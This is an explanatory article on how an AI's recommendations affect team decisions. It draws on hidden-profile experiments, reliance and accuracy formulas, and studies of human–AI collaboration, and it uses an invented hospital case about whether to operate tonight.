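# How an AI should present its recommendations to a human team

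## Team decisions and the AI's part in them

A team decision is a choice that two or more people make together. Hospital teams, flight crews, juries, company boards and grant panels all make them. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) gives two reasons for using a group even though one person would be cheaper and faster. People accept a decision more readily when they took part in it, and a group has more knowledge to draw on than any one member. Research supports the claim about acceptance, but the gain from extra knowledge is much less dependable because groups often fail to use what their members know.

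AI systems now often take part in team decisions by recommending an option, and they may add reasons, evidence or a level of confidence. The best way to present a recommendation depends a good deal on how groups decide and on the mistakes they make before any AI is involved.

### From private opinions to a joint choice

Most team decisions pass through similar stages, though rarely in a neat order. Members arrive with some facts and usually lean towards one option. They pool their facts and discuss what the facts mean. Then the team decides by voting, by talking until everyone agrees, or by leaving the choice to a leader who has heard the others. Christensen and Larson (1993) point out in *Collaborative medical decision making* that in medicine this happens on morning rounds, in case conferences and in consultations.

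In an invented example, called the "hospital case" from here on, three doctors must decide late in the evening whether to operate tonight on a 74-year-old woman with a blocked bowel, or to give her fluids, drain her stomach through a tube and look again in the morning. The surgeon leads the team, and the others are an anaesthetist and a junior doctor. An AI that has processed the patient's record and scans recommends operating tonight. But the junior doctor has learned from the patient's daughter that the patient took a blood-thinning tablet that afternoon. The tablet is not in the record, so the AI and the two senior doctors don't have this information. It makes operating tonight riskier and may be reason enough to wait, but the team can weigh it only if the junior doctor mentions it and the others take it seriously.

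An AI can take several roles in such a meeting. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) describes a range from assistive tool to participating member. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar range, from fixed instruments to partners that adjust their suggestions as people respond. In the hospital case, an AI used as a tool might measure the swelling on the scan and leave the doctors to interpret it. An adviser would recommend surgery and stay out of the conversation. A teammate would join the conversation. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition under which such a system tests assumptions, debates claims and proposes solutions. A facilitator would guide the discussion and need not favour any answer. It might ask each doctor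 for information the others have not yet heard, or summarise where they disagree.

A team could also give the AI a vote. Gonzalez and colleagues hold that people must sign off on consequential decisions because an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm, and counting its vote fits poorly with that principle. If two of the three doctors wanted to wait and one wanted to operate, an AI vote to operate would turn the majority into a tie.

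These roles overlap in practice. A chatbot can retrieve a lab result and then argue about it. Zercher and colleagues note that whether people treat such a system as a tool or a team member depends partly on the role it takes in the interaction.

### Why groups fail without an AI

Psychologists use a task called the hidden profile to study groups' failure to use what their members know. In this task, members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Brodbeck and colleagues give the example of managers deciding which of two companies to buy. There are six arguments for company A and three for company B, all equally strong. Every manager knows all three arguments for B, but the six for A are divided among the managers.

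| | Arguments known for A | Arguments known for B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| Manager 2 | a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| Manager 3 | a5, a6 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a6 | b1, b2, b3 | A |

If the team voted at the start of the meeting, every member would choose the worse company. Only sharing the arguments scattered among them can reverse that result. When each member's own facts already point to the best option (a "manifest profile"), a quick vote gives the right answer and a long discussion doesn't improve the choice.

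Stasser and Titus (1985) ran the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, with psychology students at Miami University. Each group of four discussed three fictitious candidates for student body president and chose one, after members had privately marked their own preferences. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each, and all the profiles included neutral facts. In some groups every member read the complete profiles. In the others each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, although the four members together had all the information. A was chosen by 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, but by only 18% of the 38 groups whose members had each read part of the profiles.

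Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions that members brought with them. Where the scattered facts made B look best to everyone, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Across the whole experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead in private support, and that candidate won in 43 of them. Nor could the students plead surprise, since the experimenters had told them that other members might hold facts they lacked. (Stasser and Titus use "best" in a narrow sense, for the candidate whom most of the available facts support. There was no outside standard of correctness.)

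Later experiments repeated the result with other people and other tasks. Brodbeck and colleagues report that the share of unaided groups that solve a hidden profile is mostly between 0% and 30%, in studies that included experienced practitioners as well as students. A meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, as cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when all members had all the information. Conflicting interests do not seem to be the main cause. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had the same goals and were paid for success, and most groups still chose the inferior option.

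Doctors also tend to discuss the facts they share. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) asked teams of three physicians to diagnose two hypothetical patients. Facts that everyone knew came up earlier and more often than facts that only one physician knew, and teams that pooled more of the unshared facts made more accurate diagnoses. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000) formed 24 teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student, and showed each member a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing the patient. Teams gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often when the crucial information appeared in only one version. All of these experimenters built the hidden profile on purpose, so their figures measure how badly groups cope with one, not how often working teams meet one.

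### The information asymmetries model

Brodbeck and colleagues combined the explanations for this failure into the information asymmetries model, which describes three faults in how groups handle information. All three slow members' learning from one another, but they harm the decision only when the facts form a hidden profile.

Negotiation focus means that members trade opinions and look for the majority position when they should be trading facts. Brodbeck and colleagues cite a study of juries in which about a third worked this way, voting early and often, while another third went through the evidence before discussing the verdict. A full agenda encourages the habit. In another experiment, groups made an average of 36 decisions in 56 minutes and paid attention to little besides each other's opinions. Early agreement encourages it too. If the surgeon opens the hospital meeting by saying she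 would operate, and the anaesthetist nods, the team may settle on surgery before anyone has asked what the family said.

In the model, discussion bias is the tendency to mention and repeat some facts more than others. Part of this bias arises because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each of *n* people who know a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the group hears it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 30%, a fact known to all three doctors comes up about 66% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Groups also repeat shared facts more once someone has raised them, and members prefer to mention facts that support the option they already favour. Longer discussion helps because the group eventually runs out of shared facts it hasn't yet mentioned. Negotiation focus makes discussion bias worse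 because a group that votes early stops before reaching that point.

Evaluation bias affects facts that members do share. Members find information more believable when someone else can confirm it, which psychologists call social validation, and nobody else can confirm a fact that only one person knows. People also rate information they already had above information they hear from others, and they examine unwelcome facts harder than welcome ones. The junior doctor might therefore mention the tablet, only for the others to dismiss it as hearsay. Brodbeck and colleagues allow an exception for information that comes with its own proof, such as a chart shown in a boardroom. A photograph of the tablet packet might serve as proof in the hospital.

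Researchers disagree about how much each fault matters. In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) conclude that the harm comes from pooling too little information overall, not from a bias towards shared facts. They also found that groups sometimes missed the best option even when nothing went wrong in the discussion, so the fault in those cases lies in how individuals judge what they hear. If they are right, an AI that only gets the team to mention more facts will solve at most part of the problem.

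Some groups do better when their members disagree at the outset. Brodbeck and colleagues report two experiments in which this helped. In one, members who disagreed talked longer and learned more from each other. In the other, they also made better choices, even when nobody had started with the right answer. Stasser and Titus had looked for the same benefit in 1985 and not found it, so disagreement doesn't always help. Groups also benefit when members know who is expert in what, because they can then ask the right person and have a reason to believe the answer. In the hospital case, the surgeon might only need to know which of her colleagues had spoken to the family.

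### High stakes, and the step from one person to a group

A decision is high-stakes when a wrong choice does serious harm and is hard to reverse. Such decisions are often hurried too. The hospital case has all of these features, and its possible errors are unequal, since a fatal delay is worse than an unnecessary operation. Decision quality therefore has to mean how often the team chooses correctly, weighted by the harm each kind of error does. Hurry matters because it cuts discussion short while shared facts still dominate. But Brodbeck and colleagues accept that sticking to a first preference can be an advantage when a slow decision would itself do harm.

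In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of people working with AI and found a shift since 2020 towards applied, higher-stakes work. Aviation, military operations, emergency response and healthcare were all well represented, but games were too.

A bigger difficulty is that most research on human–AI collaboration, as Zercher and colleagues observe, has looked at one person working with one AI. Individual results aren't enough to predict how a team will perform, because that also depends on how its members influence each other in discussion. Suppose that each of three doctors, deciding alone, would follow a wrong recommendation 40% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If they voted without talking, a majority would follow it about 35% of the time. If a single doctor who saw the error could always persuade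 the other two, the team would follow it only when all three missed the error, or about 6% of the time. If a single doctor who believed the AI could always persuade the other two, the team would follow it about 78% of the time.

An AI's recommendation can also alter that conversation. Using the information asymmetries model, Zercher and colleagues reason that an AI holding all the facts in a hidden profile would recommend an option that nobody in the room preferred, which would disrupt a premature agreement. An AI holding only some of the facts would tend to recommend what members already favoured, and could make them more confident in a mistaken choice. The hospital case is of the second kind, because the surgeon and the anaesthetist have read the same record that the AI processed. Its recommendation may feel like an independent opinion, but it rests on the same incomplete facts, and the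 junior doctor now has to disagree with both two senior colleagues and the AI's recommendation. A doctor who consults the AI alone does not face this social pressure. Only a few experiments with real groups have tested how far this reasoning holds.

### What a designer can choose

The people who build or buy the hospital's AI can choose how its recommendation reaches the team, though not which doctor hears about the tablet. The recommendation might be the single word "operate", or it might include a probability, the evidence from the scan, the case for waiting, or a list of what the AI had no data on, such as medicines missing from the record. If it is on the screen when the doctors walk in, it can shape their first opinions. Showing it only after each doctor has written down a judgement prevents this.

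During the discussion, the AI could stay silent or advocate for its recommendation by giving reasons and answering objections. If the surgeon asks why the operation cannot wait until morning, an AI built for advocacy would give its best case for operating tonight. A designer could also build the AI to encourage dissent, either by acting as a devil's advocate, a participant assigned to argue against the leading option, or by asking whether anyone knows something that is not in the record.

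Manner is how the AI comes across, including its tone, how sure it sounds, and whether it has a name and a voice. Authority is the standing the hospital gives the AI. The doctors might be free to ignore its recommendation, or they might have to record a reason for overruling it or get a senior colleague's approval. Such a rule could determine whether speaking up seems worth the trouble to the junior doctor, who has one unconfirmed fact and the lowest rank in the room.

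## What a team gains and loses by accepting the AI's advice

A team gains from accepting the AI's advice when the advice is right and the team would otherwise have missed it, and loses when it gives up its own right answer for a wrong one from the AI. A hospital could easily count how often its doctors do what the AI recommends, but the count would go up by one in either case, so it couldn't show whether a decision to operate, for example, helped the patient.

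### Acceptance, trust and appropriate reliance

Acceptance is the share of decisions in which the team's final choice matches the AI's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. Trust is an attitude, roughly the members' belief that the AI is good at its job and their willingness to depend on it. People can trust an AI and still reject its recommendation, as the surgeon might once she hears about the tablet. They can also accept a recommendation they distrust, for instance because it is late and nobody wants to argue. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its recommendation when it is wrong. Teams over-rely on the AI when they follow wrong recommendations and under-rely on it when they reject right ones, and many teams do both.

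Acceptance also includes cases in which the AI changed nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that people choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own earlier judgement. Suppose the doctors judge 100 patients before they see the AI's judgements. They agree with the AI on 70 patients and keep those decisions, and they switch to its view on 12 of the other 30. Their acceptance is 82%, but their reliance is 40%.

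### From acceptance to accuracy

For a choice between two options, such as operating and waiting, three numbers determine how often a team is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the rate at which the team follows the AI when it is right, and *q* the rate at which the team follows it when it is wrong. Then:

team accuracy = *a*·*p* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *q*)

The first part covers right recommendations that the team follows. The second covers wrong recommendations that the team rejects, because rejecting the wrong one of two options means choosing the right one. The three invented teams below each make 100 decisions with an AI that is right in 80 of them.

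| | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Acceptance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 72 | 12 | 84% | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Discerning team | 76 | 8 | 84% | 76 + 12 = 88 |
| Deferential team | 78 | 19 | 97% | 78 + 1 = 79 |

The ordinary and discerning teams accept the AI's advice equally often, yet the discerning team makes eight more correct decisions. The deferential team accepts its advice most often and does worst.

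A team that always followed this AI would get 80 decisions right. To beat that score, a team has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. The discerning team rejects 12 wrong recommendations and four right ones, so it beats the AI. The ordinary team rejects eight of each, so it only matches the AI's score, and its discussions don't improve its accuracy.

A design change that makes people more accepting will often raise both *p* and *q*. Subtracting the old accuracy from the new gives the effect:

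change in accuracy = *a*·(rise in *p*) − (1 − *a*)·(rise in *q*)

Accepting more of the AI's advice helps only if the team gains more correct decisions than it loses. The ordinary team accepts 90% of correct advice (*p*) and 60% of wrong advice (*q*), while the deferential team accepts 97.5% and 95%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the deferential team gains six correct decisions per 100 and loses seven. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the deferential team gains about seven and loses fewer than two.

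This arithmetic treats every error as equally bad. If some errors are worse than others, the team has to multiply the gain by the harm of rejecting a right recommendation, and the loss by the harm of following a wrong one. Suppose the hospital counts a fatal delay as five times as bad as an unnecessary operation. If all 100 recommendations were "operate", the deferential team would prevent six more fatal delays than the ordinary team (30 units of harm) and perform seven more unnecessary operations (7 units), for a net benefit of 23 units. If all 100 were "wait", it would avoid six unnecessary operations (6 units) and cause seven more fatal delays (35 units), for a net harm of 29 units. The hospital might therefore reasonably ask for more discussion before its doctors accept "wait" than before they accept "operate".

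A third option changes the formula. If the doctors could also transfer the patient to another hospital, they might reject a wrong recommendation and still choose badly. Let *r* be the chance that the team finds the best option after rejecting a wrong one. The second part of the formula becomes (1 − *a*)·(1 − *q*)·*r*, so a rise in *q* reduces the number of right decisions by only *r* times as much as before. If *r* is 50%, the deferential team does better, getting 78.5 decisions right compared with the ordinary team's 76. The more options a team has, the less it gains from spotting an error, unless it can also find the right answer.

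### How well people tell good advice from bad

Most people are not very good at telling whether an AI's advice is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists or doctors performing colonoscopies. Others judged online reviews, news headlines, possible deepfakes, or whether a defendant would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people initially disagreed with it in about a third of cases. When it disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

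Holding firm was a poor habit in these disputes because the AI was usually right. It disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Taken at face value, those averages mean that people got about 17 or 18 of every 34 disputed cases right, when always switching to the AI's answer would have gotten them 21.

Guo and colleagues think the usual way of measuring reliance makes it hard to judge whether people should trust the AI more. They point out that people working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations. The usual definition also depends on hindsight, so a near toss-up that went badly counts the same as following the AI when it was obviously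 the weaker guide.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first judgement and the AI's. Suppose the AI alone would get 80 of 100 cases right, more than the doctors alone, and the ideal decision-maker would get 90. Collaboration could then add ten correct decisions. With the AI's help, the doctors get 82, so they have missed eight of those ten. Now suppose that an ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly as often as the doctors do would get 88. Two of the eight missed decisions come from following the AI too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other six come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Encouraging these doctors to trust the AI more, or less, could recover at most two decisions. To recover the other six,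 they would need a better way to tell which recommendations to doubt.

In their own data, Berger and colleagues find that people use the advice too little overall and can't distinguish good advice from bad well enough.

### What a team can gain

AI advice usually improves people's performance, even when they use it clumsily. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports them as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with an AI beat people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large gain. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). When people chose from a fixed set of options, as most teams in this field do, the shortfall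 was 0.27. Open-ended work such as writing showed a small gain instead, though it could have been due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that only classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots. They used 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first set. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

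The newer figures warrant some caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably lags behind the newest models. Both analyses combine speed, accuracy and quality. They give a fair idea of the general direction, but a hospital could not use them to predict how its own teams would do.

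Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. The death rate among such patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced an AI that warns staff when a patient may be about to deteriorate. Other changes in the hospitals over the same period may account for part of the fall.

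CONCERN, another early-warning system, turns the timing and frequency of nurses' checks on a patient into an hourly risk score. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses often notice a change in a patient's colour or alertness and start checking more often, but that their notes may not lead anyone to act. The score lets a doctor act on what a nurse already suspected. AMIA, an American association for medical informatics, reports that in a study across two health systems CONCERN lowered the risk of death by 35.6% and shortened the average stay by more than half a day.

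An AI can also correct a mistake that the whole team shares. Three doctors who trained in the same hospital and have read the same record may all overlook the same rare condition, and more discussion won't necessarily reveal it. The AI will make mistakes too, but if they are different from the doctors' mistakes, it may catch the condition they missed.

Accepting a recommendation can also save time, which matters when a patient is getting worse, but people may overestimate the saving. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Software developers in that study took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that they had finished 20% faster. Coding is very different from making bedside decisions, and AI tools have improved a great deal since the study, but the developers'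 misjudgement is a good reason to time a team before claiming that the AI has made it faster.

### What a team can lose

The most direct harm from accepting the AI's advice is following it into an error. Morey, Rayo and Woods measured this by asking 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants did well if they rated emergencies high and other patients low. The researchers compared performance with no AI, with an AI estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations highlighting relevant vital signs, and with both.

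Participants told emergencies from non-emergencies 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the AI's estimates were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the estimates were most misleading. A 100% loss would mean that they were equally worried about both kinds of patient, and a larger loss would mean that they were more worried about the patients who were safe. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the estimate made little difference.

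Without the AI, nurses easily handled some of the cases it got wrong. The nurses and the AI therefore had complementary strengths, and a good division of attention would have used both. But the nurses lost their advantage on these cases when they saw the AI's misleading estimates. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell which estimates were wrong, not that they were lazy or consciously handed the decision over.

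Whether such an AI helps on average depends on how often it misleads. If every estimate were either the best kind or the worst kind, the gains and losses would cancel out when between 31% and 41% of estimates were misleading. Many AIs would mislead less often than that. But Morey, Rayo and Woods distrust averages in this setting because frequent small benefits can hide a rare catastrophe. They want organisations to test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, poorly and very badly. Nearly all their participants were students, and each judged the cases without a colleague. On a real ward, a second nurse might catch the error, or might be looking at the same misleading estimate.

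Advice from a single source also makes people's judgements more alike. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation based on the experimental data. People who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers converged, and they lost some of their "unique human knowledge", or what people know that the AI does not. In the simulation, groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

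A group can get worse even as all its members get better. If nine doctors each make the right diagnosis 70% of the time, with independent errors, and vote without discussing the case, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, because the others usually outvote a doctor who is wrong. If all nine instead repeat the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80%, even though each doctor's has risen by ten points. With only three doctors, the unaided majority would be right about 78% of the time, so copying the AI would help a little. The danger grows with the size of the group and with how closely its members follow the AI.

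*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, cites earlier work in which people who saw one another's predictions made less diverse predictions and were sometimes less accurate as a crowd. It describes AI as a new form of this social influence, since many people can privately consult the same authoritative source. Committee members who each ask the same chatbot the night before a meeting may believe they reached the same view independently.

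The hospital team is small and talks things over, so Fügener's simulation applies to it only loosely, but the loss of unique knowledge is more relevant. If the recommendation persuades the junior doctor that operating must be right, she may never mention the tablet, and the team will lose the one fact that could have corrected the AI. Fügener and colleagues suggest giving each person different, tailored advice, and report that this worked well for both individuals and the crowd.

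Finally, someone who stops forming her own views may gradually lose the ability to form them. Berger and colleagues count this loss of skill among the risks of AI advice. In a later account from Purdue University, Alok Gupta, one of Fügener's co-authors, similarly says that AI can raise a person's productivity in the short term while eroding knowledge gained from experience. Neither of Vaccaro's two analyses can settle whether this happens, because the experiments they pool mostly measure performance on the immediate task.

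However, some evidence suggests that AI advice can teach people something and leave their errors varied. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which one group had AI help for the first 15 cases and none for the next 15. The benefit lasted after the help stopped. On the later cases, this group also made fewer errors in common than people who never had the AI, with an average common-error score of 18.4 against 31.9. A group that had a reduced amount of AI help during training was more accurate than the people without AI but scored 29.4, so its members still tended to make the same mistakes. The experiment covered only 30 cases and removed the AI halfway through, so the results may not hold for a hospital that uses AI continuously for years.

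### Should a team simply follow a very accurate AI?

If people can't tell good advice from bad, and the AI is better than they are, perhaps they should stop second-guessing it. An opinion post on UX Tigers, a user-experience website, argues that for a growing number of tasks people make things worse by trying to help. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this habit with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it.

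The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this argument. When the AI was better than people alone, combinations fell short of the AI by 0.54. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to always follow its advice. With photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

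epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study of 46,912 visits to six emergency departments, in which triage nurses predicted whether each patient would need admission to hospital. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the results.

In-Mind gives several reasons why people interfere with an AI system that performs better than they do. They underestimate how good it is, even when they have seen its accuracy figures, and they tend to trust human judgement over a machine's. They also want to contribute, particularly if they are legally responsible for the result. A senior doctor who only approves the AI's recommendations may feel that she isn't doing her job.

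The case for accepting the AI's advice also gets stronger as the AI improves. If an AI is right 99 times in 100, a team that catches the one error but also overrules two right recommendations would have done better to accept all 100. Few committees seem likely to correct more errors than they introduce over a long run of routine cases.

But a single accuracy figure covers very different cases. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations. In 90 cases the record is complete, and the AI gets 87 right. In the other ten the record lacks an important fact, and it gets only three right. A team that always followed the AI would get 90 right. If a member knew the missing fact in each of those ten cases, and the team then chose the other option, it would get 94 right. To improve on the AI here, the doctors need to know something relevant that it doesn't and recognise that it matters, but they don't have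 to be better than it in general. Gonzalez and colleagues add that AI systems can fail with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, which are also the conditions that past accuracy figures describe least well.

People who are less accurate than the AI on average can still improve a team's decisions. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) sets out two conditions under which people and AI together can beat either alone. They must tend to be right more often when they are more confident, and they must make different mistakes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, adding human judgements to a group of machines improved object recognition even though the machines were better on average. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar result from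 more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but people often knew the right diagnosis when the AI failed, and mixed groups were more accurate still.

In both projects the researchers combined separate judgements mathematically, so nobody had to persuade anyone else. The results show that people's answers contained useful information, but not whether a team would use it well in a meeting. The emergency-department study shows that people's answers don't always contain such information.

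Berger and colleagues tried a simpler way of keeping judgements separate. A person and the AI decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The researchers estimated the results by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

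The method's advantage came from accepting the AI's answer more often. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it in 71% of disputes, about twice the rate at which people who received advice switched to a correct answer. But the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of disputes where it was wrong. The method beat ordinary advice by about 10 points when the AI was right and lost to it by about 12 when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the method is better overall if all errors do equal harm. By a rough calculation, it is no longer better if errors in the cases where the AI is wrong do about three times as much harm as the others, as they might well in a hospital.

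A team could also follow the AI on some cases and decide others itself. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) reports two main experiments in which 902 people classified photographs, with ten possible answers for each. In some conditions people could pass a photograph to the AI, the image classifier GoogLeNet Inception v3, and in others the AI could pass one to them. The combination beat the AI alone only when the AI chose which photographs to pass on, and this worked even with people who were poor at the task. People chose badly because they didn't know which photographs they would get wrong. Teaching them a good rule, to keep the photographs they were sure of and pass on the rest, helped only slightly, though they followed it faithfully.

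More recent work points to a similar division. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) used a mathematical model and data from another image experiment to find the best use of limited human time. In the best arrangement, the AI handled the relatively easy cases alone, people worked with its help on cases where the two were about equally good, and people handled the relatively difficult ones alone. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although it can't show that the division was the cause.

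The case for following the AI is strongest for routine decisions, where somebody has measured its accuracy on similar cases and the people involved have nothing to add. A hospital could reasonably stop holding meetings about those. Tonight's patient is harder to classify. An AI can pass a case to people when it has low confidence, but nothing in the record shows that a tablet is missing, so it may be quite confident about operating. Only the junior doctor has a reason to doubt the recommendation, so the result depends on what she does with it and how the other two respond.

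## How a group weighs an AI's recommendation

A group may catch a bad recommendation that one person would miss, or its members may talk one another into accepting it. The few experiments in which people had to discuss an AI's recommendation and decide together have produced mixed results.

### Whether discussion catches bad advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared people who used an AI alone with people who used the same AI in groups. They hired 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read short profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile came with the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that many American states have used for this purpose. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and the other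 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which talked in an online chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Everyone had practised on eight cases with feedback, so they had seen COMPAS make mistakes.

The groups' final answers matched the AI's recommendation 73% of the time, compared with 60% for individuals. Groups followed more of the right recommendations than individuals did (76% versus 63%), but also more of the wrong ones (68% versus 53%). Group discussion therefore made under-reliance less common and over-reliance more common.

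These two changes almost cancelled out because COMPAS was right on only about 57% of the cases in the researchers' pool. At that accuracy, by the accuracy formula, a 13-point rise in *p* and a 15-point rise in *q* add less than one correct decision per 100. The groups actually got 57.8% right and the individuals 55.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would have added about ten correct decisions per 100.

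Groups had some advantages. When they overturned a wrong recommendation, members rated their confidence in the decision at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. But groups overturned the AI in only 32% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 47% for individuals. Groups were also more even-handed on one measure of fairness. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while groups were only about two points less accurate. The other fairness measures showed no reliable difference.

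Natali, Marconi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reliance in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 of whom worked alone and 24 in teams of four. Everyone first answered privately. A simulated chatbot then gave its own answer with reasons, and its answers were right on 13 of the puzzles. The researchers made its first nine answers correct so that the students would trust it before the errors began.

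The chatbot improved the results of both individuals and teams, and it helped weak performers most. But discussion with other students seemed to help more than the chatbot did. Natali and colleagues conclude from error rates and students' reports that teams relied on the chatbot less than individuals did. There were only six teams, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

### How the AI enters the argument

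Chiang and colleagues also read their groups' chats, which give some idea of why the groups followed COMPAS so often. The software posted the AI's recommendation as the first message in every chatroom, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Others argued from the defendant's profile and cited the AI as support. Some members reposted the recommendation to remind the others, and a few groups discussed how often the AI had been wrong in practice. Some groups never mentioned the recommendation.

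Groups also used the AI's recommendation to break ties. In one group, a member thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he wouldn't. The third suggested they "just go with the machine", since they couldn't agree. The first member then gave way.

Using the AI as a tiebreaker can be reasonable if it is right more often than a coin toss, but it ends the discussion just when someone may have a good reason to disagree. Suppose the surgeon wants to operate, the junior doctor wants to wait, and the anaesthetist can't decide. If the AI recommends operating, that would settle the matter. But the doctors may be split because one of them knows something relevant that the others don't, and that is a reason to ask another question before counting the AI's opinion.

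A firm objection could have the opposite effect. In another group, one member thought the case could go either way and noted that the machine predicted a new offence. A second disagreed, because the defendant had offended only twice and the first time was as a juvenile, and persuaded the other two members. Chiang and colleagues suggest from chats like these that groups accept the AI's answer when their members have weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member is sure that it is wrong. This would explain why the groups overturned fewer wrong recommendations but felt more confident when they did. The explanation is still a conjecture, and the pattern it describes is reassuring only if the confident member is usually right.

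Having more varied members did not solve the problem. The researchers had earlier asked participants to judge some cases without the AI, and used the answers to identify 13 groups whose members thought very differently about race and the seriousness of the charge. These groups matched the AI's recommendation 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but they were not reliably more accurate. The researchers warn against reading much into the comparison because there were so few varied groups.

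### How much weight people give to an AI's opinion

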